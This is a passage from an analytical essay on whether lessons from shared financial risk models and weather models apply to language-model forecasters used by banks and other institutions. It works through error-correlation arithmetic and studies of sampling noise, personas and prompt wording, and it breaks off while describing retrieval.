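# Where financial and weather model precedents fail to transfer to language model forecasters

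## Earlier shared models and language-model forecasters

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can estimate the probability of a future event, such as euro area inflation being above 3% next March. A language-model forecaster combines such a model with a prompt, search tools and a rule for averaging several answers into one figure. Banks, fund managers, insurers and ministries can run one. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so many of these institutions would end up using the same model or closely related ones.

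The danger is correlated failure, in which many institutions make the same forecasting error at the same time. A bank that overestimates the chance of an interest rate cut mostly hurts itself, but if most banks make that mistake together, they buy the same bonds and discover the error on the same day.

Institutions have shared models before. Since the 1990s, large banks have measured their trading risk with versions of one method, and weather services around the world depend on a handful of global models. Both cases seem to offer warnings about AI, though how well those warnings apply depends on what the older models did and how language-model forecasters differ from them.

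### What each model takes in, computes and puts out

A bank's value at risk is the daily loss that it estimates its portfolio will exceed on only a stated small share of days, such as 1%. The bank calculates it from its current holdings and past market prices. In the simplest version, the bank applies the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days to what it holds today, which gives 500 hypothetical profits and losses. The fifth-worst loss is roughly the 1% value at risk. If that loss is €10 million, the bank expects to lose more than €10 million on two or three trading days a year. The figure doesn't measure how large the losses on those days will be.

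J.P. Morgan published its version of the value-at-risk method in 1994, and from the late 1990s international rules let banks use their own value-at-risk models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. Banks applied the same method to much the same price history, though not all with the same software, so when markets became more volatile their estimates rose together and each bank had a reason to cut its holdings. Supervisors could check the method by counting the days on which losses exceeded the estimate, a test known as backtesting. A related precedent is the Gaussian copula, a formula for the chance that many borrowers default together, which firms widely used to price mortgage-linked securities before 2008.

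Numerical weather prediction starts with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, buoys and ground stations. A computer merges them into one estimate of the atmosphere's present state on a three-dimensional grid. It then uses the equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this step until the forecast extends to next week. The output is the temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall at every point on the grid. Weather services usually add an ensemble forecast, a set of runs from slightly different starting states. The spread of the results is meant to show how uncertain the forecast is.

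A language-model forecaster receives a prompt containing the question, the exact terms for judging it true or false, instructions and, in most designs, documents found by a search step called retrieval. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, uses these probabilities to draw one at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After some paragraphs of written reasoning, it produces a forecast such as "35%". Because the draws are random, a second run on the same prompt may produce 30% or 45%. This variation is called run-to-run noise, and forecasters often average several runs to reduce it.

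An institution adds its own setup to the model: the prompt, private data, tools, any further training (fine-tuning) and the averaging rule. It does not control the training of the underlying model, including the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. The usual measure of the resulting forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 35% scores 0.4225 if the event happens and 0.1225 if it does not.

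A risk manager can recompute a value-at-risk figure by hand from the prices and the holdings, but the language model's "35%" is generated text, and there is no stated formula for reproducing it from the inputs.

### August 2007

Among financial precedents, writers on AI have drawn most directly on the hedge funds that ran market-neutral quantitative equity strategies in 2007. A computer ranked thousands of shares by measures such as price relative to company assets, or recent price movement. Each fund bought the shares at the top of the ranking and sold short those at the bottom, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the fund held equal amounts on both sides, a general rise or fall in the market cancelled out. This left a small, fairly steady return, which the funds multiplied with borrowed money. Their managers drew on much the same published research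 and data, and many ended up with overlapping holdings that nobody had planned.

In the week of 6 August, several of these funds had losses far larger than any in their records. The main American share index rose on 7 and 8 August, while they were losing money. Hedge funds do not publish their positions, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reconstructed the episode from share prices. They simulated a simple strategy of the same family, which buys the previous day's losing shares and sells short the winners. Without borrowing, it lost nearly 7% between 7 and 9 August, then earned most of that back on 10 August. A fund with several dollars of positions for each dollar of capital would have lost several times as much.

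They first published their explanation in 2007 and extended it in 2011 with transaction data. They proposed that somebody had to close a large portfolio of this kind in a hurry, possibly a fund or a bank trading desk that needed cash because of losses in quite different markets. Closing it meant selling the shares it owned, which pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short, which pushed those prices up. Every other fund with a similar portfolio then lost on both sides. The losses reached lenders' limits and triggered the funds' own rules for cutting positions, so these funds placed the same orders and moved prices further. When the selling stopped, prices quickly reversed.

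Khandani and Lo call this a hypothesis, and they base it on a simulated strategy and market data because the funds' own books were private. The rebound is the strongest evidence for it, since price moves caused by forced orders reverse within a day, whereas those caused by bad news about the companies would not have.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a study of AI agents that advise investors, correctly cites the August 2007 episode as a case of funds with similar holdings cutting their borrowing together. The funds held similar positions, relied on borrowed money and followed rules that forced them to sell. They did not need to share a model, and it isn't clear that they shared a forecasting error either, since the shares they had bought did recover. The episode is therefore good evidence that similar action can be ruinous, but much weaker evidence about what happens when many institutions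 receive the same wrong probability.

### Why weather errors rarely spread

Weather services come closer to literally sharing a model. Running a global model takes a supercomputer and a worldwide stream of observations, and only a few centres do it, among them the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the national services of the United States and Britain. A smaller country typically runs a finer model over its own territory and takes the conditions at the edges from a global model. If the global model puts an Atlantic storm 300 kilometres too far south, the regional forecasts that depend on it inherit the error.

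Weather forecasts have shared errors, but these rarely set off a chain reaction, because the storm does not respond to the forecast. If ten ports close for a storm that misses them, each loses a day's business, but the closures don't move the storm or make the next forecast worse. Everyone also sees the same outcome within days, so people soon learn that a forecast was bad. The exceptions are markets where people trade on the weather. Gas and electricity dealers, for example, buy and sell on temperature forecasts, so a wrong forecast that they all use can move prices.

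The two precedents therefore fail to transfer in different ways. In August 2007, participants' actions changed what they were measuring, and this didn't require a common model. Weather forecasting has a common model, but its forecasts don't affect the weather. A language-model forecaster might have either property or both, depending on who uses it and for what. For example, a rainfall forecast doesn't affect the rain, but a forecast of a bank's collapse can help cause it if enough depositors have the forecast.

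### Who applies the precedents to AI, and what they claim

The fullest official statement comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the European Union body that watches over the financial system as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list "model uniformity" among the features of AI that can endanger the system. They argue that if many institutions rely on one model or one data source, a flaw in the model or a corrupt data update could make those institutions fail simultaneously. They acknowledge that the problem is old. Risk managers learn from the same textbooks and aim at the same best practice, and four vendors supply more than half the market for financial risk software. Relying on a small set of pre-trained AI models, they argue, carries risks like those of relying on a few credit-scoring models.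 They say only that AI "may" make this kind of herding worse.

Cecchetti and colleagues have thin evidence for that step. The market shares come from a commercial website that tracks software sales. A table in the report links model uniformity to four of five sources of systemic risk, but the links rest on the judgement of the committee members, who do not say how large any of them is. Cecchetti and colleagues also note that language models give different answers to the same query at different times, while traditional algorithms give the same answer on every run. That difference counts against their analogy, but they do not work out how it affects model uniformity.

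The International Monetary Fund's concern is less with the model than with the information it receives. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) argues that future flash crashes, sudden price collapses that last minutes, may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. Two quite different models could react this way to the same headline. He adds that authorities should avoid policies that favour a small set of approved AI providers, but allows that well-governed AI might make decisions more diverse. Three weeks earlier, in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Adrian (2026) focused on speed and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions, and did not claim that users of one model would err together.

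On 18 November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), a special feature of its twice-yearly stability review. The feature's central claim, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), is that reliance on a small group of AI providers can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks. ECB staff had already warned in *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024) of more herding and more closely correlated markets if adoption became widespread.

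If a provider's service goes down, or a government cuts off access to it, many forecasters who depend on it stop at once. This is a serious operational problem, but it does not make any forecast wrong. Correlated failure, as used here, requires the service to keep running and return the same mistake to everyone.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes the claim most relevant to shared models in *AI and Financial Stability* (2025), his slides for a conference at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. He argues that the neural networks institutions use will probably be more alike than the human-centred arrangements they replace, because a single vendor may have an effective monopoly on some kinds of important data and there are few AI engines to choose from. Many firms would like their own network, but few can afford the staff, computing power and unique data. The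 more similar the networks, the more closely the firms' risk-taking moves together. Danielsson does not mention value at risk or August 2007, but the dangers he lists (speculative attacks, liquidity crises, selling spirals) are familiar ones. He also describes the opposite case, in which an AI system classifies a shock as minor, buys while others are selling, and steadies the market.

Some early experiments complicate the concern that language models will herd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports one by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a classic experiment on financial professionals with language models as the participants. Each participant received a private hint and could see what earlier participants had chosen. The models followed their own hint 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants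 ignore their own hint and copy the crowd, appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions, against roughly 20% for the humans. In separate simulations, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared language models with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and reward. The language models were less prone to behaviour resembling a bank run, but also behaved less uniformly and less predictably.

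Both results come from artificial settings and concern copying or coordination, so neither settles the question of shared error. In the replayed experiment, the private hints differed by design. When institutions all ask one model for a probability, their "private" information comes from a common source, so they can all be wrong at once even if each ignores the crowd completely.

### How many institutions use them

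Nobody has published a count of institutions that use language models to forecast. The available surveys measure something broader, and their results differ.

ECB president Christine Lagarde said in a speech on 1 October 2026, *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026), that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, which produces text or images (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*). Using it may mean no more than summarising documents. She also said that 5% of asset managers give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, a share she expects could rise (ECO, *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial*, 2026).

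Portfolio's *Kimondták az európai alapkezelők, mekkora elbocsátási hullámot hoz a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports on a survey of 125 European fund and asset management firms by the European and Luxembourg fund associations. Of these firms, 121 use generative AI in some form. AI is used for investment research at 78 firms, portfolio construction at 16, and risk modelling or stress testing at 12. These categories don't show whether firms use AI to forecast, since research could mean asking for the probability of a default or shortening an annual report. About 70% of the firms named outside AI products and providers as an investment priority, which suggests that many will buy from the same pool of suppliers.

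General surveys help even less. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports an ECB study in which around 70% of some 6,000 euro area firms used AI to some degree in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology that year, according to EconoTimes' report on the November paper. The gap of fifty percentage points comes more from differences in definitions and samples than from differences in behaviour, and the November paper warns that surveys from different sources are not directly comparable. Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025) reports that over 75% of British financial firms use AI, up from 58% two years before, based on data collected by the Bank of England and the financial conduct regulator. That figure covers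 AI of every kind, including fraud detectors that have nothing to do with language.

It seems safe to say that most large European financial institutions use language models and that few let them act alone. It is not known how many institutions take probabilities from a language model, which models they use, or how much weight those probabilities carry in the final decision, so any estimate of the present danger is uncertain too.

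### The arithmetic of a shared error

How much sharing matters can be put in a formula. Suppose that N institutions each run a forecaster on the same question. Call a forecaster's error the distance between the probability it returns and the probability that the available evidence would justify: a forecaster that returns 0.70 where 0.60 is justified has an error of +0.10. Suppose further that errors average out to zero over many questions, that every forecaster's errors have the same variance, and that every pair of forecasters is equally alike. The variance of the average of the N errors is then

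**(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²**

Here N is the number of forecasters, σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error, and σ is the typical size of that error. ρ is the correlation between two forecasters' errors across questions. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.

Squaring the sum of N errors gives N squared errors, each averaging σ², and N(N − 1) products of two different forecasters' errors, each averaging ρσ². Dividing the total by N² and rearranging gives the expression above. Its first part shrinks as forecasters are added, but its second part does not depend on N, so adding forecasters cannot reduce it.

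With σ² = 0.0125, ρ = 0.8 and N = 100, values chosen for illustration rather than measured, a single forecaster is typically off by about 0.112, or 11 percentage points. The error of the hundred forecasters' average has variance 0.2 × 0.0125 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.010025, so the average is typically off by about 0.100. If the errors were independent (ρ = 0), the variance would be 0.0125 / 100 = 0.000125 and the typical error about 0.011, nine tenths less than a single forecaster's. Averaging the hundred correlated forecasters reduces the typical error by only about one percentage point, which makes them about as accurate as one and a quarter independent forecasters.

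Each institution acts on its own forecast rather than on a pooled average, but the same numbers apply if we split each error into an error shared by all the institutions and a remainder specific to each. With ρ = 0.8, the shared error has a typical size of 0.10 and the remainder a typical size of 0.05. When the shared error is +0.10, an institution avoids overestimating only if its remainder is −0.10 or lower. If the remainders follow a bell curve, about 98 of the 100 institutions overestimate together. With independent errors, the number would be close to 50, and the overestimates and underestimates would largely offset each other in the market.

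In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same expression for trading decisions and put measured numbers into it. Lo, who reconstructed August 2007, is a co-author. The team gave seven language models 64 invented market scenarios, averaged five answers from each model per scenario, and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of such models cannot bring it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of roughly one half between the models, which did not all come from the same company.

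The figure does not apply directly to forecasts. Ross and colleagues correlate leftover trading behaviour, some of which may be sensible, and they leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance. Averaging five answers also removes run-to-run noise that an institution asking only once would still have, so the correlation between single answers would probably be lower.

Estimates of ρ for forecasts can also be misleading, because researchers can rarely observe the justified probability and tend to compare forecasts with outcomes instead. Suppose several forecasters all give a probability of 0.5 for heads in a series of fair coin tosses. On each toss they all miss by 0.5 in the same direction, so their errors correlate perfectly even though nobody has made a mistake. Part of any error correlation computed from outcomes therefore comes from chance in the outcomes rather than from shared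 mistakes.

The formula makes it easier to place the differences between the old models and the new ones. Randomness in the answers adds to the part of the error that cancels across institutions, as do differences in setup if they are large enough to matter. Shared training data and shared evidence from the web add to the part that does not cancel. Updating determines when an error arrives and whether it reaches every institution on the same day. Traceability, the ability to follow a bad forecast back to its cause, determines how long the error lasts. The formula does not cover a forecast's effect on the world, which is what distinguished the hedge funds of 2007 from the ten closed ports.

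## Random outputs and differing prompts

Random answers seem to protect naturally against correlated failure, because run-to-run noise largely cancels out across many institutions. How much they protect depends on how large the randomness is and whether institutions keep it or average it out.

### Where run-to-run noise comes from

Most of the noise comes from sampling, the random draw of each next fragment of text. The probabilities for the draw come from scores that the model computes for the fragments, by way of a function called softmax:

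**pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)**

Here zᵢ is the score of fragment i, pᵢ is the probability of drawing it, and the sum runs over all the fragments the model can produce. T is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. Suppose the text so far ends in "Forecast:" and only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: 2 for "20%", 1 for "30%" and 0 for "40%". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 2 they are about 51%, 31% and 19%. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring fragment more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the fragment with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

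The forecast number is the last of many draws, and it depends on the reasoning written before it. If an early draw leads to a sentence about how rarely such mergers close on time, the scores for the final number will differ from those in a run that began with the regulator's friendly remarks. Much of the noise in a forecast therefore probably arises well before the model produces the number.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate this randomness in practice, although in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting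 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip does its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see, so the differences look random to them.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the more familiar explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The calculations that produce a model's answer hardly ever combine numbers in a way that depends on that order, and the same set of requests gives the same results every time. According to a summary of the post on OpenAI's developer forum, a thousand runs of one prompt in a test by He's company produced 80 different answers. After He's team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all thousand runs produced the same answer.

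Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on the probabilities themselves. They ran four small open models on single chips, mixing each test question into batches of 2 to 16 requests, and repeated every configuration 50 times. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the sizeable changes were in fragments with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. This is because, under the softmax formula, a small change in a score far above the rest leaves its probability close to 1, but the same change can put either of two nearly level scores ahead.

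A model's candidates for its final forecast, such as "20%" and "25%", often have nearly equal scores, so rounding errors in the computation may be more likely to change a forecast than most other text. This is an inference, because Fu and colleagues used general knowledge questions. They also expect larger variation when a model runs across several chips, as the largest models do, but they did not test this.

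### Risk formulas and weather ensembles

Given the same holdings and past prices, a value-at-risk formula produces the same figure at every bank. Some banks simulate random price movements instead of replaying past ones, but an analyst chooses the distribution and can reproduce the result by reusing the random seed. So when markets became more volatile, random variation in the calculation did not keep banks with similar portfolios from getting similar figures. Language model forecasts can vary between runs and between prompts, which makes these forecasters less prone to fail together than the formula was in this respect.

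Weather forecasts deliberately vary from run to run. In 2017 the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had 51 members, according to Lang's *Combining EDA and SVs to initialise Ensemble forecasts*. One run started from the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and the other 50 started from altered versions of it. The centre's scientists produce some of the alterations by merging the observations repeatedly, each time with small random changes to the data that are about as large as the instruments' errors. They calculate others by finding the small changes in the starting state that grow fastest over the first days of the forecast.

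Weather forecasters also perturb the model while it runs. A global model cannot compute each thundercloud separately, so it uses approximate rules for the combined effect of clouds on the air around them. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY47R3 Part V Ensemble Prediction System* describes one scheme, in use since October 1998, that randomly strengthens or weakens the effect of such rules. *Perturbations in the ECMWF ensemble* (Buizza, 2022) describes another, which represents energy that passes from motions too small for the grid to larger ones it can resolve. Each perturbation thus represents a known source of uncertainty. Forecasters can also check the design, because over many forecasts the spread of the members should roughly match the error of their average.

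The size of a language model's sampling noise depends on the temperature, which developers choose largely for the quality of the text, and on the scores the model learned in training to give possible next words. Neither was designed to represent uncertainty about the future, so doubling the temperature widens the spread of forecasts even though the future is no less certain. The spread may still carry some information, since a model whose scores strongly favour one answer will vary less. But an institution that gets 28%, 30% and 31% from three runs learns how repeatable the forecasts are and very little about how wrong they might be.

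Even a well-designed ensemble has a limit that also applies to repeated runs of a language model. All 51 members use the same model, so they share any flaw in it that the perturbations do not represent. Forecasters also cannot treat the starting data as an independent check on the model. Leutbecher and Palmer (2008) point out that errors in the starting state cannot really be separated from errors in the model, because estimating the starting state involves a forecast from the model.

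### A threshold example

It helps to divide the part of a forecasting error that is specific to each institution into two, a setup effect and run-to-run noise:

**error = shared error + setup effect + run-to-run noise**

The setup effect is the difference an institution's setup consistently makes to its answer on a given question, while the noise changes with every run.

Suppose that many banks each ask the same model for the probability that a certain funding market will freeze within three months, and that each bank sets aside extra cash if the answer is at least 25%. The available evidence justifies 30%, so all of them should set aside cash. But a shared error has lowered the model's average answer over a very large number of runs by 8 percentage points, to 22%. If the banks' answers differ only by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the noise raises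 the answer to 25% or more for about 27% of banks, and the other 73% wrongly fail to set aside cash.

If each bank averages ten runs, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √10, to about 0.016. An answer 0.03 above the centre then becomes rare, and about 97% of the banks fail to act. If setups also differ, with effects that have a standard deviation of 0.06, about 65% of the banks fail to act with single runs and 69% with averages. Averaging reduces the random disagreement but not the disagreement caused by differences in setup. The last column of the table gives the results when there is no shared error and the central answer is the correct 30%.

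| What differs between banks | Standard deviation of their answers | Fail to act, central answer 22% | Fail to act, central answer 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, one run each | 0.050 | 73% | 16% |
| Noise, average of ten runs | 0.016 | 97% | under 1% |
| Setup and noise, one run each | 0.078 | 65% | 26% |
| Setup and noise, average of ten runs | 0.062 | 69% | 21% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When the model is right, noise makes some banks fail needlessly, so averaging clearly helps. But when a shared error has pushed the central answer across the threshold, some banks survive only because of noise, and averaging removes that protection.

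Averaging runs improves each bank's own forecast, even in the case where 97% of the banks fail together, so no bank has a reason to keep the noise for the sake of the others. A bank's forecast from a single run typically differs from the justified 30% by about 0.094 (the square root of 0.08² + 0.05²), and averaging cuts this to about 0.082.

The same trade-off appears over many questions. Suppose the justified probability is 30% each time and the shared error varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10, the illustrative size used earlier. Without setup effects, an average of 33% of banks fail to act when each uses a single run, and 31% when each averages ten runs. But averaging also raises the chance that more than nine in ten fail on the same question, from about 13% to 24%. Adding setup effects to the ten-run averages lowers that chance to about 10% but raises the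 average share of failures to 34%.

All of this assumes that each bank runs the model itself. If a data vendor runs it once and sells the answer to all of them, the noise in that single run becomes part of the shared error. The 73% is then the chance that every bank fails, rather than the share of banks that fail.

Averaging runs is already normal practice. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic tested which runs are worth averaging. They drew three runs from each of five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament, then scored every permitted combination of five runs. The best combination used two runs from one model and one each from three others. They conclude that a second run from the same model adds little because its forecast is so close to the first.

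The test is weaker than it sounds because the limit of three runs per model ruled out using five runs from one model. The winning team could have used three, though, and didn't. Aitchison and colleagues also gave all runs on a question the same search results, so the noise in their data came only from sampling and the hardware. Forecasters that do a new search on every run would vary more.

### How large the noise is in practice

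*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement. Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks survey chief financial officers every quarter, and one question asks them to rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. Graham and colleagues had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, predict 6,075 answers that executives of listed companies gave between 2002 and 2025. They prompted the model to answer as the company's chief financial officer on the survey date. The prompt included the company's industry, revenue, staff numbers and similar details, along with up to twelve of the executive's earlier answers, if there were any. The model could search the web, but they instructed it to ignore anything published after the survey date.

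They ran every prompt three times. About 96% of the variance in the 18,225 results came from differences between survey responses, and about 4% from differences between runs of the same prompt. The standard deviation across the three runs averaged 2.2 points. If probability forecasts were equally steady, their noise would be 0.022 rather than the 0.05 assumed above. About 91% of the banks in the example would then fail to act if each used a single run, so randomness would offer little protection even before averaging reduced it.

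That comparison is loose, because a level of optimism is not a probability. More importantly, the 96% shows that rerunning the prompt changes the answer little, but it can't show how far the stable part of the answer is off. Variance between responses is not shared error, and most of it comes from real differences between the responses. For example, finance chiefs had different concerns in early 2009 than in 2021, and some people score everything high. A perfect forecaster would also have nearly all of its variance between responses.

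In the study, the model's answers averaged 56.6 and the executives' 60.1, a gap of about 3.6 points that rerunning the model would not close. The model's scores accounted for 27% of the variance in the executives' answers. Given how widely those answers varied, this implies that a typical prediction missed by about 15 points even after correcting for the model's average bias. That error is nearly seven times as large as the spread between runs, whereas in a good weather ensemble the two would be similar in size.

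The task also limits the study. Graham and colleagues asked the model to predict what a particular person would say, and they stress that they did not test predictions of the economy. Each of the 6,075 answers was a separate target, whereas banks that ask a model about next year's inflation all have the same target.

### Company profiles and personas

For each quarter of the CFO study, Graham and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the executives' answers. The ratio averaged 0.26 for executives taking part for the first time and 0.90 when the prompt contained a person's past answers.

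The prompts for first-time respondents described different companies, in different industries and places, and the model could look up each one. Yet the answers stayed within about a quarter of the human range. The information that separated the answers existed nowhere else, because nobody publishes individual survey responses.

The two groups contain different people, so the ratios alone do not prove that the past answers made the difference. Graham and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by removing parts of the prompt for the same 3,594 responses. With only the company profile, only web search, or both, the model's scores explained about 10% of the variance in the executives' answers. With only past answers, they explained 31%, and with the full prompt, 38%. This test measures closeness to the human answers instead of spread, but it also suggests that the past answers made the difference.

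Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tried to create variety without private information in an earlier Bank of Italy experiment, described in *Prompting for Policy*. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fill in 50 rounds of the ECB's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, covering 2013 to 2025. They prompted it with 2,368 personas, each a short description of an expert, such as an economist who studies business cycles in the euro area and the United States. Every persona received the same ECB press release and recent economic data. Another 100 sets of forecasts used no persona.

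The personas made no measurable difference to accuracy and produced hardly any disagreement. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation among the personas in a typical round was 0.030 percentage points, a little under a fifth of the 0.164 among the human forecasters. For long-term inflation, it was 0.009, compared with 0.210. On most questions, at least half the personas gave exactly the same figure. Iadisernia and Camassa sampled at a temperature of 1, so even this small spread includes run-to-run noise, and the effect of the personas was smaller still.

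The personas nearly agreed with one another, but their forecasts were not close to the outcome. In the rounds up to 2023, their median forecast of the following year's inflation missed by an average of 0.95 percentage points, about 23 times the standard deviation among the personas. The median human forecast missed by 1.00. Nobody could have foreseen much of the inflation of those years, so not all of the miss was a mistake. But the human forecasters disagreed noticeably, so some of them must have been less wrong than others, while the personas were almost all wrong by about the same amount.

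Part of this uniformity follows from how Iadisernia and Camassa chose the personas. They started from a public collection of about 370 million and kept only those centred on Europe, knowledgeable about monetary policy and neutral in tone. The last condition removed the optimists, the sceptics and the critics of central banks, who might have disagreed more. They also note a conflicting result from an earlier simulation of the American survey, in which personas modelled on its actual participants improved accuracy somewhat. Even so, a bank that tells its model to reason like a cautious Frankfurt economist should not expect the prompt to make its forecast independent of other forecasts.

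### The wording of the prompt

Instructions on how to reason seem to affect forecasts more than assigning the model a persona does. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved after the models' training ended. One prompt only asked for a probability. The other 37 added or changed something, such as a request to start from how often similar events had happened, a warning against overconfidence or the offer of a tip. They set the temperature to zero to keep noise low.

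In the main analysis, 35 of the 37 variants made no reliable difference to the Brier score. The other two made it worse by about 0.03, a large change given an average score of around 0.21. One of these told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, revising a starting probability with each piece of evidence. A second study tested 18 longer prompts and two more models. Again, no prompt reliably helped, and one written by experienced human forecasters made forecasts worse.

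Prompt wording has little effect on accuracy, but two prompts with equal Brier scores can still produce different forecasts. In the second study, the average forecast over the same questions was 38.4% with one prompt and 50% with another. The changes were larger on single questions than on average. Asking for the historical frequency first improved the Brier score by an average of 0.016 in the simpler of two analyses. But the effect had a standard deviation of 0.106 across questions and models, so the score became clearly better or worse on many questions. Near the middle of the scale, a change of 0.1 in the score corresponds to moving the forecast by about ten percentage points. The setup effect of 0.06 in the threshold example therefore seems a reasonable size, at least for forecasters like these.

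Schoenegger and colleagues gave the models no documents, so the models had only their training to rely on. They mostly answered close to 50%, and small changes in the instructions could push their answers in either direction. In the Bank of Italy experiment, every persona came with the same press release and the latest figures, and the answers hardly changed. Wording probably matters less when every prompt includes the same good evidence. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments differ in many other respects, including the model and the kind of question.

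Neither team measured whether different prompts lead to errors on the same questions and in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) criticizes research on language-model forecasting in general for concentrating on accuracy and neglecting error correlation. Schoenegger and colleagues have forecasts from 38 prompts on the same 100 questions, and somebody could use them to estimate the correlation directly.

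### Private data and converging prompts

If personas make forecasts differ only a little and wording makes them differ moderately, private data are the most promising source of real differences. The CFO study supports this for one unusual task. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also cites some evidence from groups of models that discuss a question with each other. In one experiment, giving each participant its own share of the evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving everyone the same documents. In another study, discussion improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model.

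Banks do hold information that others lack, such as their customers' payments and loan repayments. How much this makes their forecasts differ must depend on the question. An executive's earlier survey answers were close to ideal evidence because the model's task was to predict that same person's next answer. A bank's records could be nearly as useful for predicting whether one of its own borrowers will default. They would be much less useful for predicting an election or next year's euro area inflation. On such questions, which large institutions are most likely to have in common, a bank's forecast would rest mostly on evidence that its competitors also have.

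It is unknown whether institutions' prompts are becoming more alike. Banks, insurers and ministries treat their prompts as internal documents, which may be why no published study seems to compare them. The nearest evidence concerns specialist developers. Aitchison and colleagues describe a standard recipe, shared by the whole field, that includes structured prompting, search and averaging. For their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues collected ready-made forecasting prompts from several published papers and generated others with free tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone at a bank can do the same in an afternoon, and many who do will end up with prompts from the same few sources.

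Competition puts little pressure on firms to converge on one prompt, because so far almost no prompt has proved clearly better. Prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's generators did not reliably produce more accurate forecasts than a plain request for a probability. A firm that already has an unusual prompt therefore loses little by keeping it. But firms also have little reason to write their own, since copying one takes less work.

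Convergence on a common prompt would matter even if that prompt were no less accurate than the ones it replaced. In the threshold example, suppose all the banks adopt one prompt, the central answer stays at 22%, and the banks have no private data to tell them apart. Setup effects then no longer make their forecasts differ, and with ten-run averages the share that wrongly fails to act rises from 69% back to 97%. A harmful prompt, such as the instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, would also add to the shared error. A risk committee could easily recommend that instruction to everyone because it sounds like good professional practice.

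## Searching the same web for evidence

In most designs, the institution writes only a small part of the text the model receives. The rest comes from retrieval, so two banks with quite different prompts may still forecast from the same few news reports.

### From the question to the evidence

Suppose two banks want the probability that the European Commission will approve a merger of two airlines by 30 June. Each bank's model starts by writing search queries. One might write "airline merger Commission decision" and the other "airport slots competition remedies". Each query goes to a search provider, which keeps an index, a stored copy of many web pages arranged for quick lookup. The provider's software ranks the pages by the words they share with the query or by their closeness in meaning, and returns the top results. The forecaster then selects passages from these pages and adds them to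 the model's input.

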